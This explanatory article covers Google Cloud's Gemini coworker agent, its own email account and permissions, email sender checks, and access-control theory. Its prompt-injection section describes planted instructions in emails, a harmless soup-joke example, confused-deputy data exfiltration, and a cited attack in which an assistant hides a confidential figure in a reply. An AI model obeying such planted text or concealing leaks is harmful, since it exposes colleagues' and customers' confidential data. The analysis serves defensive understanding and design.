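# Google Cloud's Gemini workplace agent and its own email address

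## What Google announced and the terms needed to follow it

The Gemini agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that carries out office work for companies. Google Cloud, the part of Google that sells computing services to businesses, announced it on 8 October 2026 at an annual event called Gemini at Work. A user gives the agent an objective, such as preparing a briefing for tomorrow's meeting, and the agent plans the steps, opens the files and applications it needs, and returns the finished briefing. Google also offers a second form, the coworker agent, which has a standing role in a team. It has its own email address and its own account in Google Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail, Drive, Docs and Calendar.

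A separate account changes which files the software can open and whose name appears on its work. The account's email address may also let outsiders send text to the software, because anyone who learns the address can write to it unless the company blocks outside mail.

### The announcement

Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, presented the agent in a keynote. Google Cloud's *Let’s talk agents* gives the venue as Hangar One, on Moffett Federal Airfield in Mountain View, California. *Gemini at Work 2026* (Kurian, 2026), a written version of the keynote, describes a "single, universal agent for work" that answers questions, handles office tasks, makes images, and writes and runs code. Google is competing with other technology companies to sell virtual office assistants, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code*.

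Dotson (2026), in *Google Cloud introduces Gemini agent to change enterprise work*, quoted Kurian's promise that customers would "delegate an outcome and come back to finished work." This is the main difference from a chatbot, which writes an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. An agent picks a tool and uses the result to pick the next one, perhaps for dozens of steps, while the person does something else. Users can follow the work in a task folder, which Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian-language report *Google привносить агентний ШІ в Gemini*, described as displaying the agent's reasoning, its code and the parts of the job it has passed to helper programs, or sub-agents.

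The agent can work outside Google's own applications. Сизов listed Microsoft 365, Slack, Jira, Git and several kinds of company database among the systems it connects to, along with any server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI models. An emailed request could therefore lead the agent to change a database or a code repository, if the company has connected that system and given the agent access.

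The agent uses several models. Simple tasks may go to Gemini Flash, a small, fast model, and long ones to Argon, a flagship Google model. Dotson reported that customers could also choose Anthropic's Claude models from the first day. Models differ in how easily hostile text can manipulate them, so a security test of one model is weak evidence about a product that may use another to process the same email.

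### The assistant and the coworker

Europa Press' *Google Cloud lanza el Agente Gemini unificado* (2026) describes the two forms most clearly. The personal assistant works inside the Workspace applications an employee already uses and draws on their calendar, team, projects and documents. In Google's example, the employee asks it to arrange a meeting with the usual group of regional event managers without giving any names or email addresses. The assistant can fill in the names from the employee's working history.

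A coworker agent exists only if the company sets one up. The team then treats it much like another person. Colleagues can tag it, email it, share material with it or add it to a group chat, Сизов wrote.

In the older arrangement, usually called delegated access, the software acts through a person's account with that person's permissions. A coworker agent instead has its own user-like account, called an agent account.

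The account behind a coworker agent's email address is new, and it sets the agent apart from a personal assistant. The address alone doesn't, because Gemini Spark, a personal agent Google introduced earlier in 2026, also has a dedicated Gmail address (The Next Web, *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague*). Spark can pull in context from Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications on its user's behalf, and its address is one more way for a person to reach it.

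Press coverage of the launch blurred the difference between temporary sub-agents and lasting agent accounts. The Gemini agent can split a job among sub-agents, which Europa Press described as temporary and created afresh for each task. Dotson wrote that the agent can "spin out smaller coworker agents" with their own storage and with addresses ending in @agents.company.com, where company.com stands for the customer's domain. Sood (2026), in *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work*, mentioned specialised sub-agents and coworkers with email addresses in a single sentence, as if they were the same thing. Unlike a temporary sub-agent, which disappears when its task ends, an agent account stays and collects mail, files and shared folders over the months.

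### One job from start to finish

Suppose Ana runs regional events at a company whose events team has a coworker agent. She emails the agent that the Lisbon meeting has moved to a new venue and asks it to correct the planning document in the team's shared folder. Based on the features Google described, the job would run roughly as follows.

Ana's message arrives in the agent's own mailbox. The agent's software passes the text to a language model, which produces a plan to find the folder, open the document, change the venue and write back. The software then requests the folder from Drive, which checks whether the requesting account is on the folder's sharing list. Ana shared the folder with the agent's address last month, so Drive grants access. The agent could not open a salary folder that nobody had shared with it. This fits Dotson's report that coworker agents have access only to the context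 that users or team members provide. The agent edits the document under its own name and replies to Ana from its own address.

An *account* is an entry in the company's identity system to which other people and programs can grant permissions. A *permission* allows a particular action on a particular item, such as viewing a folder or editing a document. The agent's software holds an *access token*, a string of characters that the sign-in system issues and the software attaches to every request instead of a password. The token represents an account, usually allows only certain kinds of action (such as reading mail but not sending it), and expires after a set time. Like a hotel key card, it works for whoever holds it, so a stolen token is nearly as useful as a stolen password until it expires.

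If Ana had used the assistant in her own account, the token would have represented her. Drive would have applied her permissions and opened the salary folder if she was entitled to see it, even though the job had nothing to do with salaries. This would violate a security rule called *least privilege*, which says that an account should have only the access its task needs. A separate account makes it possible to follow the rule, but someone still has to limit the agent's access. If the events team shares its entire drive with the agent to save time, the agent can access everything in it.

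A token ties a request to an account but doesn't prove which program sent it. For that, engineers use an *attested identity*, a cryptographic credential that the computing platform issues to a particular program. Google Cloud advertises that its agent platform gives every agent "a cryptographically secure identity for a clear audit trail." People use the email address to find the agent, and other machines use the credential to check that a request came from it, but neither shows that the request was sensible.

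An *audit log* is a record of which account did what, to which item, and when. After Ana's job, it would list the agent's edit to the planning document under the agent's name. Сизов reported that log entries for the coworker agent's actions are tied to the agent rather than to a person. According to Europa Press, Google says this helps with supervision and with catching odd behaviour early. Agents' traffic also passes through an *agent gateway*, a checkpoint where software applies company rules to each request. Europa Press compared Google's version to a firewall with AI.

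None of this determines who is responsible for a mistake. Ana asked for the change, a colleague may have set up the agent, and an administrator approved its permissions. A company that wants one person to be responsible for the agent has to appoint a *named owner*.

### How an email reaches the agent, and what the sender checks prove

Suppose the new venue in Lisbon writes to the agent directly. The venue's mail server looks up agents.company.com in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, to find the server that accepts mail for that domain. It then connects to that server and delivers the message. The protocol for this exchange dates from the early 1980s and has no built-in way to verify who sent the message. The sending server supplies a return address, and the message has a separate "From" line that the reader sees. A forger can write anything in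 either.

Mail providers have since added three checks, which all rely on records that the owner of a domain publishes in DNS.

- Sender Policy Framework (SPF) is a list of the servers that may send mail for the domain. The receiving server looks at the return address and checks whether the machine that connected to it is on that domain's list.
- DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) is a digital signature. The sending server computes it from the message with a private key, and the receiving server tests it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the signing domain vouched for the message and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way.
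- Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) links the other two to what the reader sees. SPF and DKIM can both pass for some domain that never appears on the screen. DMARC requires at least one of them to pass for a domain that matches the "From" line, and it lets the domain's owner ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or refuse mail that fails.

Together these checks make it much harder to forge mail from a domain whose owner has set them up strictly. If a message appears to come from Ana's company but fails DMARC, the receiving server can reasonably discard it.

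A pass is weaker evidence than people tend to assume because it identifies only the domain a message came from. Mail from any free Gmail account can pass the checks for gmail.com. A fraudster can register a new domain, publish all three records and pass, because they own the domain. Mail from a stolen account passes because it leaves through the right servers with the right signature. An honest supplier may also forward someone else's document that contains a hostile passage. An agent therefore needs other evidence to decide whether to act on a message's contents.

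### Why a language model may obey the wrong text

*Prompt injection* is text in material an AI reads, such as an email, that the AI wrongly treats as an instruction. It is possible because a language model takes in everything as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each step, the agent's software builds that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, then the colleague's request, then the contents of whatever the agent has opened. Markers can separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the model has only learned to respect those boundaries, and no mechanism inside it enforces them, so an unusual or cleverly worded passage can still get it to follow instructions it should ignore.

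Databases once had a similar flaw. Text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command because the program joined the command and the text into one string. Programmers largely fixed this by sending the data separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. The same fix isn't available for an ordinary language model, which has no separate input for data.

In a harmless example, the Lisbon venue emails its lunch menu, and Ana asks the agent which dishes are vegetarian. Someone at the venue has added a request at the bottom of the menu for any AI system reading it to finish with a joke about soup. If the agent lists the dishes and then tells a joke about soup, the injection has worked. The venue's message passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, nobody stole a password, and every request the agent made was within its permissions.

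A planted line becomes a problem when its writer uses it to request something that the agent can do but the writer can't. For example, the venue, which has no access to the planning folder, could use a planted line to get the agent to send out a file from it. Computer scientists call a program a *confused deputy* when someone tricks it into using its own permissions for a person who lacks them.

Email makes the problem harder for a coworker agent than for an assistant that only summarises a person's inbox. The summarising assistant could, in principle, ignore every instruction in the messages it reads. A coworker agent has its own address largely so that people can email it instructions, so it has to identify which ones come from people entitled to give them. DMARC can only authenticate the sender's domain. Even a genuine message from Ana may contain a forwarded thread written mostly by other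 people.

### Who could use it

Sood reported that the agent launched in private preview for enterprise customers only, and that Google had said nothing about a wider consumer release. Сизов wrote that Google would offer it to businesses first and consumers later. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that starting with businesses would let the company deal with harder problems of security, scale and performance. Early testers included Shopify, PayPal and the sportswear brand On.

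The potential audience is far larger. Li (2026), in *Google Cloud announces 'Gemini agent' as ‘universal agent for work’*, listed the Gemini Enterprise app as one of the places where the agent runs, and Pichai said at the event that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, already use Gemini Enterprise. That figure covers Google's existing customers, whether or not they have given an agent a mailbox.

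## What Google's documents say about the agent's account and permissions

Google's clearest public promise about a coworker agent's access is in Kurian's launch post, where he wrote that coworker agents "only have access to the context that you or your team members provide." *Agentes compañeros Gemini* (Blanco, 2026), a guide in Spanish, quotes the sentence and lists what comes with the account: an email address, a calendar, Drive storage and an entry in the company directory. Google's more technical material on identifying, filtering and blocking agents mostly predates the launch, so a company has to work out which of those controls also apply to coworker agents.

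### The parts of the account

The address is on a subdomain, agents.company.com, which can have its own mail servers and DNS records, so a company could filter the agents' mail more strictly than its employees' mail. A DMARC policy published for company.com also covers the subdomain unless the subdomain has its own policy, but an SPF list covers only the exact domain it is published for. Without an SPF list for agents.company.com, mail that the agent sends from there needs its DKIM signature to pass DMARC.

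The directory entry lets colleagues find the agent by name when they write an email, start a chat or mention someone in a document. When a user mentions a person in a Google Docs comment by typing @ and their name, Docs notifies that person. If the person can't open the document, Docs offers to share it with them. If mentions of coworker agents work the same way, an employee who tags the agent to ask a quick question could also share the document with it.

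Colleagues can presumably invite the agent to meetings through its calendar. An invitation's title and description are free text, so other people's words can reach the model through the calendar as well as through email.

The agent can keep files between jobs in its Drive storage. A file in a user's own storage belongs to that user, while a file in a shared drive belongs to the organisation. If the events team's agent saved a list of Lisbon hotels in its own storage, the agent account would own the list, and Ana could open it only after the agent shared it with her. When the agent edits a document that Ana owns, she remains the owner and the edit appears under the agent's name.

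Blanco describes the setup as much like that for a new employee. An administrator creates the agent's account, and then someone on the team shares the project folder with the agent's address. In this case the agent is a Viewer, so it can read files but not change them. Ana's agent would need the Editor role to correct the venue. Drive normally applies a folder's permissions to everything inside it, including files added later. If a colleague puts a contract in the planning folder next spring, the agent will be able to read it, and the colleague may not remember that the agent has access.

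The folder-sharing procedure comes from a post on the developer site dev.to, as does the story Blanco uses to explain its appeal. A product manager connected an AI assistant to his whole Drive to prepare a quarterly summary. Hours later an engineer asked the assistant for a weekly update, and the update included a passage from a confidential draft about the manager's salary and bonus. Blanco warns that outsiders cannot verify the story. The mechanism is plausible, though, because the assistant had the manager's own access and both files were in the same account.

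### How far "context" reaches

Kurian uses the word "context", which is broader and vaguer than "permission". Context that someone provided clearly includes a folder shared with the agent, as well as an email sent to it, the email's attachments and any older messages quoted in it.

It is less clear whether the agent can open company-wide files. An employee can set a Drive file so that anyone in the organisation can open it, and many companies have years of files with that setting. If Google treats the agent account as an ordinary member of the organisation, the agent could open these files without anyone sharing them with it specifically. Few owners will have had agents in mind when they chose the setting, although it could be read as providing the file to everybody, agents included. A company can check whether the agent has this access by creating a harmless company-wide file and asking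 the agent to open it.

The agent could also reveal sensitive information from its memory. Dotson reported that the Gemini agent keeps a single set of memories, context and personalisation across all its communication channels and sub-agents, and "remembers everything the user tells it." That is convenient for a single user, but a coworker agent works for a whole team. Suppose Ana mentions in an email that the company may cancel the Lisbon event, and the next day a colleague asks the agent about travel plans. The agent could reveal the possible cancellation without opening any file the colleague wasn't entitled to see. Drive's sharing lists can't prevent this, because the information is now in the agent's memory. Kurian's sentence limits what information the agent can take in, but doesn't specify which teammates it can share that information with.

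Dotson lists connected systems outside Workspace, including Salesforce, ServiceNow and databases such as BigQuery and Snowflake. These systems keep their own accounts and permissions, so a Drive sharing list has no effect on them. If an administrator connects one through an account with broad access, the agent may be able to read far more there than the team shared with it in Drive.

### The identity layer underneath

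Colleagues see the agent's Workspace account. Google has also built separate controls for agents on its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which companies use to build and run them. The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026) reported that Google unveiled the platform in April 2026, renaming and restructuring Vertex AI, its earlier service for AI developers, and offering more than 200 models. Clark's *What's new in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) announced on 29 July that three security features, Agent Identity, Agent Gateway and Agent Registry, were available to all customers.

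Agent Identity supplies the attested identity described earlier. It uses SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming programs and proving those names. In a SPIFFE system, each program has a unique name, called a SPIFFE ID. When the program starts, the platform checks details such as which machine it runs on and who deployed it. If these match a registered program, the platform issues a short-lived certificate containing the SPIFFE ID. The program presents the certificate to other services and uses a matching private key to prove that the certificate is its own.

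This can also make stolen access tokens much less useful. Clark writes that Agent Identity "mitigates token theft by binding access directly to the agent runtime", the environment in which the agent's code runs. Systems usually do this by putting a fingerprint of the program's certificate in the token. The receiving service then accepts the token only over a connection from a program that holds the certificate's private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Binding doesn't help when hostile text misleads the real agent, because the request still comes from the program that holds the key.

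Clark also says that Agent Identity enforces least privilege. This enforcement applies within Google Cloud's Identity and Access Management system (IAM), where administrators decide which accounts may use which databases, storage and other cloud services. Employees, however, share Drive folders one at a time, usually without asking an administrator. An agent could therefore have very narrow IAM permissions but still have access to much of the company's Drive because employees had shared folders with its address.

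Agent Registry is a catalogue of the agents, tool servers and connections in an organisation. Teams can use it to find an existing agent instead of building another, and administrators can use it to monitor what Clark calls "agent sprawl." Both uses matter because employees can build agents without writing code, and share them across the company, using another Google Cloud tool called Agent Designer.

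Clark describes two kinds of rule that a company can apply at Agent Gateway. An IAM condition is a test that software evaluates the same way every time, such as whether a request comes from a particular agent and concerns a particular resource. Administrators can also write rules in ordinary language. These are easier to write and can cover situations that are hard to express as an exact test, but the system that interprets them can make mistakes. The gateway also includes Model Armor, a filter that checks for prompt injection, data leaks and tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading instructions in the description of a tool the agent might use.

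Clark's post appeared ten weeks before the launch and doesn't mention coworker agents. Its connection to them depends on the October material, in which Google promised an identity for every agent on its platform and, according to Europa Press, routed the agents' traffic through the gateway. A coworker agent therefore probably has both a SPIFFE ID and a Workspace account, though it is less clear how Google links them. A Drive sharing list contains an email address, while the gateway's rules may depend on the SPIFFE ID, so an administrator who wants to stop an agent has to know that both belong to the same agent.

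### The administrator's switches

Google's help articles for Workspace administrators describe less precise controls. According to Google's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, the default setting lets employees use these agents and lets the agents "request access to any Workspace data." The alternative turns off both. Permission to request data does not guarantee access to it. When Ana's agent requests the salary folder from Drive, the administrator's setting allows the request, but the folder's sharing list should still block it.

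An administrator can make exceptions for individual agents. Google's *Manage Gemini Enterprise agents for Workspace users* explains how to copy an agent's SPIFFE ID from the Agent Platform, add it to a management list and mark the agent as Trusted (the default) or Blocked. A trusted agent can request all Workspace data, while a blocked agent can get none. The list has no partial setting, such as access to Calendar but not Gmail. These settings override the general one, so a company could block agents by default and allow a few that it has reviewed. The list shows only agents that someone has added by hand, so it may omit some that are running.

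Google's *Turn Gemini Enterprise on or off for users* describes a third control, which determines whether Gemini Enterprise as a whole can use Workspace data. Administrators can set it by department or group. The controls work in combination, and the stricter one generally applies. If an administrator allows agents but turns off Gemini Enterprise's access to Workspace data, employees can still chat with an agent, but it can't read their files.

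Google wrote these controls for agents that employees use. The articles, as they stood between May and September 2026, predate the coworker agent and don't explain what happens to an agent with its own account. Blocking the agent's SPIFFE ID should cut it off from Workspace data, even if many folders still list its address. It is less clear whether its mailbox would keep accepting mail while the block is in place.

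### The November rules for agents that use Workspace

On 24 November 2026 Google released a common set of ways for AI agents to access Workspace. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presented Workspace MCP servers, a Workspace command-line interface (CLI) and Agent Gateway as a single set of security controls. An MCP server gives an AI model a list of named operations it can use, such as searching mail or creating a calendar event. A CLI provides similar functions through typed commands, which suits coding agents. Google's accompanying notice for administrators, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), also covers usage tiers and new administrator policies.

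New contract terms came with the release. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, quotes an addendum covering any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent." From 1 February 2027, such a tool must reach Workspace through a Google MCP server. Developers may not disguise an agent as ordinary software to avoid the rule, and Google can restrict the tool or suspend the developer's account if they do. The older programming interfaces will still work for agents, but with a low limit on requests, and using them will breach the terms. The change does not affect ordinary software without AI, such as a nightly backup.

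Accounts of the February rule differ slightly. Smith quotes a sentence requiring "a Google MCP", but KBY Technologies' *Google Workspace AI Agents* (2026) and gabrielanhaia's *Google Moves Workspace Agents to MCP on Feb 1* (2026) both report that the CLI will also be acceptable. gabrielanhaia adds that, from 1 April 2027, paid use of the MCP servers will be charged from the first call.

The addendum also allows developers to process Workspace data only for active tasks that a user has authorised, and requires them to delete the data when the user disconnects. They may not train models on it. Google can also impose a 30-day limit on keeping memory indexes, user profiles and maps of an organisation built from the data. Smith points out that, under that limit, an assistant with a long-term index of someone's inbox would have to rebuild it every month or do without it.

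The addendum probably doesn't bind a coworker agent. It belongs to the terms that outside developers accept when they use Google's programming interfaces, and Google doesn't need a licence from itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents*, reads the rule as one for outside agents and treats Gemini as already having access. On that reading, the 30-day limit would restrict a rival's assistant, but Google's own agent could keep information about the events team's business for years. Companies that want a limit on the coworker agent's memory should look for it in their own contract with Google.

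### Who confirms an action

The Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp reported in November 2026 that users would have to confirm before an agent sends mail, changes who can open a Drive file or makes bulk edits, and gave dates in 2027. This requirement would be the most important of the new rules for a company worried about hostile email, but the report remains unconfirmed. The clause that Smith quotes governs the route an agent takes and does not require confirmation. The February and April dates apply to the MCP rule and to billing.

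Google has a mechanism that could support such a rule. Its developer site lists a guide called *Handle user approvals with form elicitation* for the Workspace MCP servers. Elicitation is an MCP feature that lets a server pause during an operation to request human input. The agent's software sends the server a request to send an email, the server returns a form, and the software shows the form to a person, who accepts or declines. The server then completes or drops the operation. The guide is evidence that Google supports approvals, but weaker evidence that it requires them.

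The operations covered by the reported rule were also barely available to most developers when Google released the servers. In Smith's inventory of 26 November, the public Gmail server could search mail and create drafts but couldn't send, reply or forward. Google's documentation reserved those operations for partners. The Drive server couldn't change sharing. A day later, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* that Google had added sending, replying and forwarding to its documentation. A confirmation rule makes more sense when agents can send mail themselves than when they can only leave drafts for a person to send.

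If the rule is real and Google applies it to its own agent, who should confirm an action depends on whose account the agent uses. With delegated access, it is the person who is signed in. When the software wants to send a message in Ana's name, the form appears on her screen. A coworker agent acts through its own account, so the agent is technically "the user". An approval request sent to the account holder's mailbox would therefore go to the mailbox that the agent itself reads.

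Someone has to stand in for the account holder, and every candidate has drawbacks. Ana knows what she asked for, but she may have no authority over the finance team's folder that the job needs. The named owner has that authority, or should have, but may know nothing about the job. An administrator can approve any request but would soon be handling all of them. Some jobs also have no requester inside the company. If the Lisbon venue writes at midnight to ask for the attendee list, the system has to choose someone to interrupt.

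The approval form could appear in a place that only people can use. Google Cloud describes Gemini Enterprise's Inbox as a central place where people manage and monitor agents, including those on long jobs, and approvals would fit there. The design would also need to keep the agent from answering its own forms. In MCP, the server receives a person's approval through the software that runs the agent, so it relies on that software to have shown the form to somebody.

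Google's setup instructions for the Workspace MCP servers use OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where people approve an application's access to their mail. Normally a person agrees to certain kinds of access, and the application receives a token limited to them. If a coworker agent uses the same system, somebody has to agree on its behalf before it does any work, and that person decides whether the token covers only reading or also sending and deleting.

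### How Microsoft arranged the same thing

Microsoft had already addressed part of this problem. In 2025 it introduced Entra Agent ID, a service that gives AI agents identities in a company's directory, and then Agent 365, which companies use to keep track of their agents. In Microsoft's system, every agent has an *agent identity*, which identifies it as a program. If the agent also needs a mailbox or a place in a Teams chat, an administrator can add an *agent user*, an account that resembles an employee's and belongs to exactly one agent identity. The agent user has no password and can sign in only through that identity, so disabling the identity also stops the account from signing in.

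Microsoft's design is close to Google's combination of a SPIFFE ID and a Workspace account, but Microsoft explains more explicitly how the two parts fit together. Microsoft also provides for a *sponsor*, a person who decides whether an agent should keep its access and when to remove the agent. A company could appoint a named owner for a Gemini coworker agent. Recording the name in a directory field is better than keeping it in a spreadsheet, because software can then check whether that person still works there.

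Agents that work through a person's account remain common. Smith notes that Anthropic offers a Google Workspace connector for Claude that can send, reply to and forward email and move files in Drive. An employee connects it to their own account, so it has the employee's access and sends mail under their name. Claude can also be the model behind a Gemini agent that reaches the same Drive, and a company that has approved one kind of access hasn't necessarily considered the other.

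### What remains undocumented

In early December 2026, several questions a company would want answered before giving an agent a mailbox had no clear public answer. The most important is whether people outside the company can email it, which the Workspace help articles on agents don't cover. For ordinary accounts, Gmail lets administrators restrict a group of users to mail from approved addresses or domains. If that control works on agent accounts, a company could limit the events agent to mail from colleagues and a few suppliers. The default setting matters more than whether this control is available, because many administrators will never change the default.

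It is also unclear whether an administrator can turn off individual services for an agent. A company might want an agent with a calendar and Drive but no mailbox, or one that can receive mail but not send it outside the company. Administrators can turn many Workspace services on or off for employees by department. The management list for agents has only two options, Trusted and Blocked, and may not be the control that applies.

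Blanco found no price in Google's launch post, and a company needs to know whether each agent takes up a paid Workspace seat. The price also affects security, because if every agent account is expensive, teams have a reason to share one agent among several projects, and that agent will collect the folders and memories of all of them.

Companies also have to close an agent's account when nobody needs it any more, which is called offboarding. Clark quotes Kishor Patil of the retailer Best Buy, who said that his company had struggled with "orphaned service accounts, unclear ownership, and permissions that kept growing over time." Clark says Agent Identity manages an identity's life cycle automatically and removes dormant credentials. But a Workspace account also holds files and mail. When an administrator deletes an employee's account, Google offers to transfer the employee's Drive files to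 someone else, and files that nobody transfers can be lost. If an agent had kept a team's planning notes in its own storage for a year, someone would need to transfer them before deleting its account. Somebody would also have to decide what happens to mail that suppliers keep sending to the old address, and whether to delete the agent's memory along with the account.

The last gap concerns Claude, Anthropic's model. A job that uses Claude has to give it the text being worked on, which may include a customer's email or a page from a contract. Google can run Claude in its own cloud, in which case the text need not go to Anthropic's servers. But that alone doesn't determine who may keep a copy, for how long, or whether anyone at Anthropic can read it to investigate misuse. The launch coverage also doesn't make clear whether an administrator can block Claude for a particular agent. The Lisbon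 venue, whose messages might be in the text, couldn't tell which company's model had processed them.

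## What access-control theory says about a separate account

Google could settle many of the open questions about the coworker agent by publishing a help article, but other consequences of a separate account follow from how permissions work, whatever Google does. Computer scientists have studied permissions since people began sharing large computers in the 1960s. Their work suggests that a separate account usually reduces what an outsider can extract with a hostile email. If several teams share the agent, though, the account can expose each team's files to the others.

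### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing secure systems. One is least privilege, which Ana's assistant would break by opening the salary folder. The paper applies this rule to every program and every user, to limit the damage from an accident or error. The rule also shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

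Under the principle of least privilege, an account should have only the privileges needed for the job at hand, but an employee's account has to cover many jobs. Ana may need the salary folder for a budget review every spring, so her account can open it all year, and so can an assistant that uses her account for any other job.

Saltzer and Schroeder call anything that can hold permissions a *principal*, and describe it as the unit of accountability. An assistant with full delegated access isn't a separate principal. Drive treats requests from Ana's assistant as hers, so her colleagues can't share a folder with her and withhold it from the assistant. A coworker agent is a separate principal, so a company can give it far less access than any employee has.

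Under another of the eight principles, *least common mechanism*, designers should minimise the machinery that several users share, because anything shared is a possible path for information between them. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend a separate copy of a function for each user over one that everybody shares. An agent that works for three teams is shared machinery of this kind, so it could carry information from one team to another.

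### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from a story that Hardy published in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy* and described as "nearly true." It took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file where it would write debugging information.

The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file and allowed the request, so the compiler overwrote the bills.

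Every component had worked as its programmers intended. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence to write in the directory, and could not specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two kinds.

Hardy preferred a design based on *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have had no capability for it.

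An email asking an agent for an attendee list resembles the file name that the customer typed, because the sender provides only words and relies on the agent's permission. A separate account changes how much permission the agent has, but the agent can still use it for the wrong person. More people can also try to direct a coworker agent, since anyone who can email it can send it instructions.

In a capability system, Ana's request would include permission to edit the planning document, and the agent would use only that permission for her job. A message from the Lisbon venue would include no permission for any internal file. Drive uses sharing lists instead, so the agent has the same access whoever writes to it.

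### An example with 5,000 files

Suppose a manager gives an AI assistant full delegated access to her account, which can open 5,000 files. A hostile email that misleads the assistant could expose any of them. The company then replaces the assistant with a coworker agent that can open only the documents shared with it. Three teams each share 40 different documents, so the same email could now expose at most 120 files, almost 98% fewer.

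A member of one team is allowed to open only that team's 40 documents, but can ask the agent about the other 80. Confidential information can leak this way without anyone trying to trick the agent. Someone planning an event might ask what the company usually pays for hotels, and the agent might answer from another team's confidential contract. Drive would have checked only whether the agent could open the contract, not whether the person asking could.

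*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with an agent that helps a company's software developers. A developer who can't open a code repository can ask the agent to retrieve material from it. An attacker who takes over the developer's account can do the same. In the example with three teams, someone who steals an employee's account could get all 120 documents instead of only the 40 that employee is allowed to open.

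The agent can reach everything that anyone has shared with it, so it could leak to an asker any of those documents that the asker isn't allowed to open. The possible leak is all 120 documents for an outsider who can open none of them, 80 for a member of one team, and zero for somebody who belongs to all three teams. If *n* teams each share *k* different documents, the possible leak is *nk* documents for an outsider and (*n* − 1)*k* for a member of one team. Each team that joins therefore increases the possible leak to members of the others.

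The rule also covers delegated access. If only the manager sees her assistant's answers, nothing leaks to her, because she can already open all 5,000 files. If colleagues can question the assistant too, its answers can reveal the contents of files they can't open, as in the unverified story of the leaked salary draft that Blanco retold. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the online identity standards body OpenID Foundation, found no popular protocol that supported agents shared by a group.

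File counts are a crude measure of harm. The manager's 5,000 files may be mostly old agendas, while the agent's 120 may include a contract still under negotiation. The counts are also the most an attacker could get, and an attack may yield only one document or none.

The three teams could avoid the internal leak by each using a separate agent, as the principle of least common mechanism suggests. A hostile email to one agent could then expose only 40 documents, and a team's members would learn nothing new from their agent. But no agent could compare the three teams' budgets, and the company may have wanted a shared agent for that purpose.

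### Answering only from what the asker may open

A shared agent can avoid these leaks if its software uses only documents that both the agent and the asker may open. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes a strict version in which ordinary software checks that everyone involved in the exchange is entitled to a document before the model sees it. In the example, a member of one team would get answers based on 40 documents.

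The check has to come first because a model can reveal what it has read in a form that is hard to recognise. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which an email assistant disguises a confidential figure as a harmless detail in a reply. A person could review the draft and send it without noticing the leak.

Instructing the model to keep each team's information separate is less reliable. Blanco calls such instructions fragile because the limit is in text rather than in the infrastructure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says part of the problem is that developers train most language models to talk to one user at a time, so the models don't learn to track who may see what. It cites tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which agents summarising meetings for several parties leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions.

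The strict check makes the agent less useful, especially when an answer has several readers. If one person from each of the three teams joins a group chat with the agent, none of its 120 documents is open to all three people, so the agent can't use any of them. The check also limits replies to people outside the company. The Lisbon venue can't open the planning document, so the agent couldn't use it to tell the venue when the guests will arrive, even though Ana would want it to.

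Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception when a person reviews the draft, because that person can consent to using the extra document. If the assistant sends mail without review, the software has to leave the document out. Companies buy coworker agents partly to avoid reviewing every message, so the strict rule would often apply to these agents.

An agent's memory needs a similar check, but a remembered fact has no sharing list. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early system called ADEPT that labelled each new file with the highest classification of any data used to make it. This rule is cautious, but it makes a harmless summary secret if any secret file contributed to it.

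*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (Sangaraju and Vissa, 2026) tests a more selective method for company data. The software records the sources behind each stored result, called its *lineage*, and withholds the result from anyone who couldn't have derived it from data they are allowed to read. Across six experiments, a simpler shared memory leaked data between departments at rates of 18.8% to 25.5%. The lineage method eliminated this leakage and preserved about 82% of the reuse that makes a shared memory worthwhile. However, eliminating the leakage required between 75% and 90% of the lineage to be on record. That is more realistic for database columns, which the method was designed for, than for a remark the agent read in an email.

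### How access builds up

Suppose each of the three teams shares five more documents a month and nobody removes any. After a year, each team has shared 100 in total. The agent can then open 300 documents, although nobody decided to give it that much access, and a member of one team can ask it about 200 that they aren't entitled to see.

People share a document with the agent because they need its help that day. They rarely have a similar reason to withdraw access, since an unnecessary permission causes no error message and other teams bear much of the risk. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same imbalance in software, where a mistake that denies access is soon noticed but one that allows it may not be. They considered ways of changing permissions at least as important as the initial settings.

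*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 research papers and open-source systems and examined five commercial agents. Most of the commercial agents gave users continuing control over permissions, but few of the research and open-source systems let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted.

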